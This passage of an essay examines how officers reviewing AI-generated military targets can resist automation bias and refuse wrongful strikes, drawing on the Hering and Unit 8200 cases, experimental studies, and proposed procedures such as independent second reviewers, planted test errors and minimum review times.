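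On 5 September 2026, 128 countries at the UN agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But at the insistence of Russia, the United States and others, negotiators deleted material including the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep those references.

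Explainability and traceability would have been the most useful of these to a doubter. An officer who can trace a recommendation back to a seven-year-old photograph has something specific to object to.

In the December draft, states were also asked to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It is unclear from published summaries of the final text whether this clause survived. Even if it did, it is not legally binding. Türkiye put on record that the references to human judgement create no new legal standard, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. In November the countries could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The text is about weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so Article 57 would be more useful to an officer who has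 a queue of names to approve.

### Hering's question and the lieutenant's silence

Petrov received only a reprimand over his logbook, but Harold Hering lost his career for asking a question. Hering was a US Air Force major with about 20 years' service, including rescue missions in Vietnam, when he began training in 1973 to launch nuclear missiles. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and held that he had no need to know. A board then recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and he later worked as a truck driver.

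Hering asked his question in a classroom, with no deadline, no enemy and no order to refuse. He may not have expected it to end his career, in which case asking it took no special courage. But it certainly took special courage to persist once the Air Force had made its displeasure clear.

Hering's question also applies to machine recommendations, though he did not face one. Missile crews could check that an order carried the right codes, but not whether the person who gave it had good reasons. Similarly, an officer reviewing a target can often confirm which system produced it, and with what confidence score, without learning why. Hering's punishment would be harder to justify in target review. Nuclear deterrence depends on enemies believing that crews will launch, so the Air Force had a reason, though not necessarily a good one, to remove anyone who might hesitate. An army that employs people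 to review targets lacks that reason, because review serves no purpose if the reviewer never rejects a target.

In January 2003, after suicide bombers had killed 23 people in Tel Aviv, the Israeli army planned to bomb a building in Gaza used by the Palestinian party Fatah. A lieutenant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was supposed to report when people were inside. He concluded that the aim was to kill whoever was there, and that this was plainly illegal. He withheld the information, and the strike did not take place. The army removed him from his post but did not court-martial him.

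Unlike the subordinate with a 30% doubt, the lieutenant believed that the order itself was unlawful. He objected to the purpose of the attack, and better sensor data could not have resolved that objection. People who distrust an AI's target usually accept the purpose and question the facts, so they can't appeal to the same rule.

He also had unusual power because only he could give the report the strike depended on. Software that combines many sources takes that power away from individuals, since it may still produce a recommendation when one analyst withholds a report. An analyst who wants to stop a strike today will probably have to tell someone, which helps everyone else judge the strike but puts the analyst at greater risk.

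The two cases show that the penalties for refusing can be severe even when the person has broken no clear rule or has a serious legal argument. Two cases are too few to establish how often armies punish people for refusing, and both became known because journalists found them interesting. An officer who quietly rejected a target and kept the job would not have made the news.

### Procedures that make refusing easier

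A procedure can help people notice that the machine is wrong, or make it easier for them to act once they have noticed. Many proposals do only one of these.

One procedure is to ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Anyone who has already written "probably a school" will at least notice the disagreement. The record also protects an officer who later has to explain a veto. But volunteers in the drone experiments gave their own answers before they received the robot's, and when the two differed they still reversed their own about six times in ten. No comparison group saw the robot's answer first, so recording a judgement may have helped a little, but it was not enough for people who could not look at the evidence again.

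Another problem is that an officer's "independent" judgement on the form may partly reflect the system's errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. An officer who has spent a year approving a system's targets may have absorbed its errors in the same way.

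Requiring two people to agree is a familiar safeguard, and the missile crews that Hering hoped to join used it. Its value depends on how independent the two people are. In the earlier example, a reviewer of 100 recommendations stopped six of the 10 wrong ones and nine of the 90 sound ones. The table adds a second reviewer who is just as good, does not know the first one's decision, and can also stop a strike alone. Its last row counts a missed target as one unit of harm and a wrongful strike as nine.

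| | No review | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful strikes | 10 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Sound targets stopped | 0 | 9 | 17.1 |
| Total harm | 90 | 45 | 31.5 |

The second reviewer is worth having if a wrongful strike is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a missed target. The figures are invented and assume that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both look at the same outdated label, they will tend to miss the same school. The Patriot operators in 2003 became more confident as reports agreed, although one fault may have produced all the reports. The 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias found that the bias affects teams as well as individuals.

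Having a second person review a strike may strengthen an officer's courage to refuse more than it improves accuracy. In the Milgram experiments, people were more likely to defy the experimenter when others in the group did so. The Cove proposes a "second pair of eyes" for AI-recommended strikes above a certain level of risk, with a fixed limit on the delay. This review would work best if the second officer came from outside the first one's chain of command, because a captain is unlikely to overrule a colonel who has just approved the strike.

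Planting wrong recommendations among the real ones is probably the most promising of the untested ideas. Managers would add targets they knew to be mistaken and make sure that none could reach a weapon. Reviewers, who normally get little feedback, would learn how often they miss such errors. If they stopped 30 out of 50 planted errors, their commander could estimate that they catch about 60% of errors of that kind, give or take 14 percentage points.

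Planted errors would also protect people who refuse. An impatient commander would find it awkward to complain about a rejected target without knowing whether it was real or a test that the reviewer had passed. The evidence for planting errors is only indirect. Many of the Australian cadets stopped trusting labels after noticing a wrong one, and Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less. According to the same research, people can also become too reluctant to use the system at all. Managers can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of, and the results help only if somebody acts on them. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who says staff routinely warned senior personnel about outdated target records, and that leaders considered the upkeep acceptable.

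A minimum review time would remove the embarrassment of being slow, because everyone would have to wait. Woodcock and Dorsey defend this sort of friction as the "space in which verification, doubt, and legal assessment occur". They also cite a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would require 167 reviewers working at once. Commanders would therefore have to hire many reviewers or strike more slowly, and they would be tempted to waive the minimum on the first day of a war, when the target list is longest. A minimum time is also no use against an incoming missile. In other cases, waiting helps only if there is information to examine, such as the flight data available to the Patriot battery that took its time and held fire in 2003.

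Armies could also let officers veto a strike without defending the decision, which would address the problem of unequal blame. NORAD's standard "no" message in 1980 worked a little like this, because sending it was routine. The danger is that officers will veto too often. Nobody learns anything from a veto without a reason, either, so the next shift may put a vetoed clinic back on the list. A sensible compromise would be a short hold that needs no justification in advance. The officer would press a button, the target would go to someone else for ten minutes, and the officer would write down the reason afterwards, with no penalty if the target turned out to be sound. Nobody seems to have tested this on military staff.

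### Warnings, options and practice

Warnings about machine error have better experimental support, though from a fictional medical task. Vicente and Matute asked volunteers to classify images of tissue with the help of an AI that made systematic mistakes. In their first experiment, they told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third nothing about its accuracy. The two figures mean the same thing, but people who heard about the errors were less inclined to follow wrong advice. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

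The third experiment added a group that received the warning but worked without the AI. This group made fewer errors than people who had both the warning and the AI. For a system this flawed, removing the advice worked better than warning people about it. An army should at least test whether its officers do better with its software than without it, though this result doesn't show that it should scrap a good system.

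If someone has measured the system's error rate, changing the screen from "94% confident" to "wrong 6% of the time" would take almost no effort. It would make officers more ready to doubt the recommendation, but it would not protect them when they act on that doubt. People may also get used to the warning and stop noticing it.

French and Lindsay want the machine to generate several options, point out facts and question assumptions, instead of recommending one course of action. They give the example of Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005. The Marines failed to notice that a car was riding too high to be full of explosives. Software could have pointed out the car's height without suggesting what to do.

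For someone who would refuse, the advantage of choosing between options is that it does not feel like defying anyone. French and Lindsay did not test this argument. A list of four ways to bomb a building includes no option to spare it, and if the software ranks the list, the top entry becomes a recommendation again. Every list would have to include "do not strike" and "check again", and the software could not always place them at the bottom.

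French and Lindsay also worry that people who only watch a machine decide will lose the ability to decide, and that their moral courage will weaken without practice. They compare this to navigation by the stars, which the US Naval Academy stopped teaching and later restored, partly so that officers could tell when their electronic systems were wrong. Linda Skitka's flight simulator experiment offers some support for the worry about ability. Participants with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to announce, while those without one noticed 97% of the same problems. Regular exercises with the software switched off would show an army whether its officers can still make decisions without it.

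However, the 2010 review concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. The West Point cadets' better results may be due as much to whom the academy admits as to what it teaches, and nobody pressed the cadets to agree with the machine.

Officers could practise refusing under pressure. An exercise might give a lieutenant a wrong target, a time limit and a general who wants the target approved, and then reward the lieutenant for holding out. The Cove's proposals would at least give that lieutenant something to say. One is a set of five questions for the legal adviser to ask, ending with "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" Five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each question and its answer, so the list would have to be shorter, or the adviser would need to ask some before the 30 seconds begin.

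Telling people that they may refuse could matter more than it seems. The Belgian researchers saw refusals only after they added such a statement to their obedience experiment, though this was not a controlled comparison. Making the statement takes little effort, and a commander who makes it in front of the whole staff will find it harder to punish the first person who refuses.

### Is it a mistake to depend on courage?

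An engineer might be slightly alarmed by a safeguard that relies on courage, since we don't design aircraft that need a heroic co-pilot to stay in the air. Courage is rare, hard to measure in advance, and likely to fail when people are tired or senior officers are present. If a targeting system kills civilians unless a lieutenant is willing to lose a career, the system is at fault, and praising brave lieutenants may distract everyone from fixing it. Such praise may even suit the people who built the system, because they can later blame others for not speaking up.

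Minab supports this objection. A link between the analyst's tool and the target database would have shown a reviewer the word "school", and reading it would have taken no courage. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, makes a similar point about automated decisions in civilian life. A reviewer needs real permission to act on an independent judgement and the practical power to do so in the time available. An appeal to courage provides neither to a reviewer who has 20 seconds and no second source.

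Even a well-designed safeguard works only if someone is willing to use it and say that the strike must wait. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed the software's alerts, and the Defense Secretary had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. A second reviewer can sign without reading, and a commander can waive the minimum review time. A safeguard that people routinely ignore may be worse than none, because the officer at the console assumes that someone else has checked.

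The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify relying on the officer at the console. Someone has to insist on the safeguards, usually a more senior person who has weeks to think instead of seconds. A colonel who refuses to put a system into service until reviewers get ten minutes per target may do more good than any of those reviewers could by vetoing a single strike. It can take courage to delay a programme that the Defense Secretary wants, and nobody will be able to identify the people the delay saved.

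So armies should design procedures that don't depend on anyone being brave, and also protect the people who are. These two aims occasionally conflict. An officer who knows that three other people will check a target may look at it less carefully, and a strict checklist can leave no room for an unforeseen objection, as the American operators found in June 1980. A good procedure therefore needs a step at which anyone involved can stop the process for a reason not on the list. People will rarely use this step, and a commander under pressure to save seconds will be tempted to remove it.
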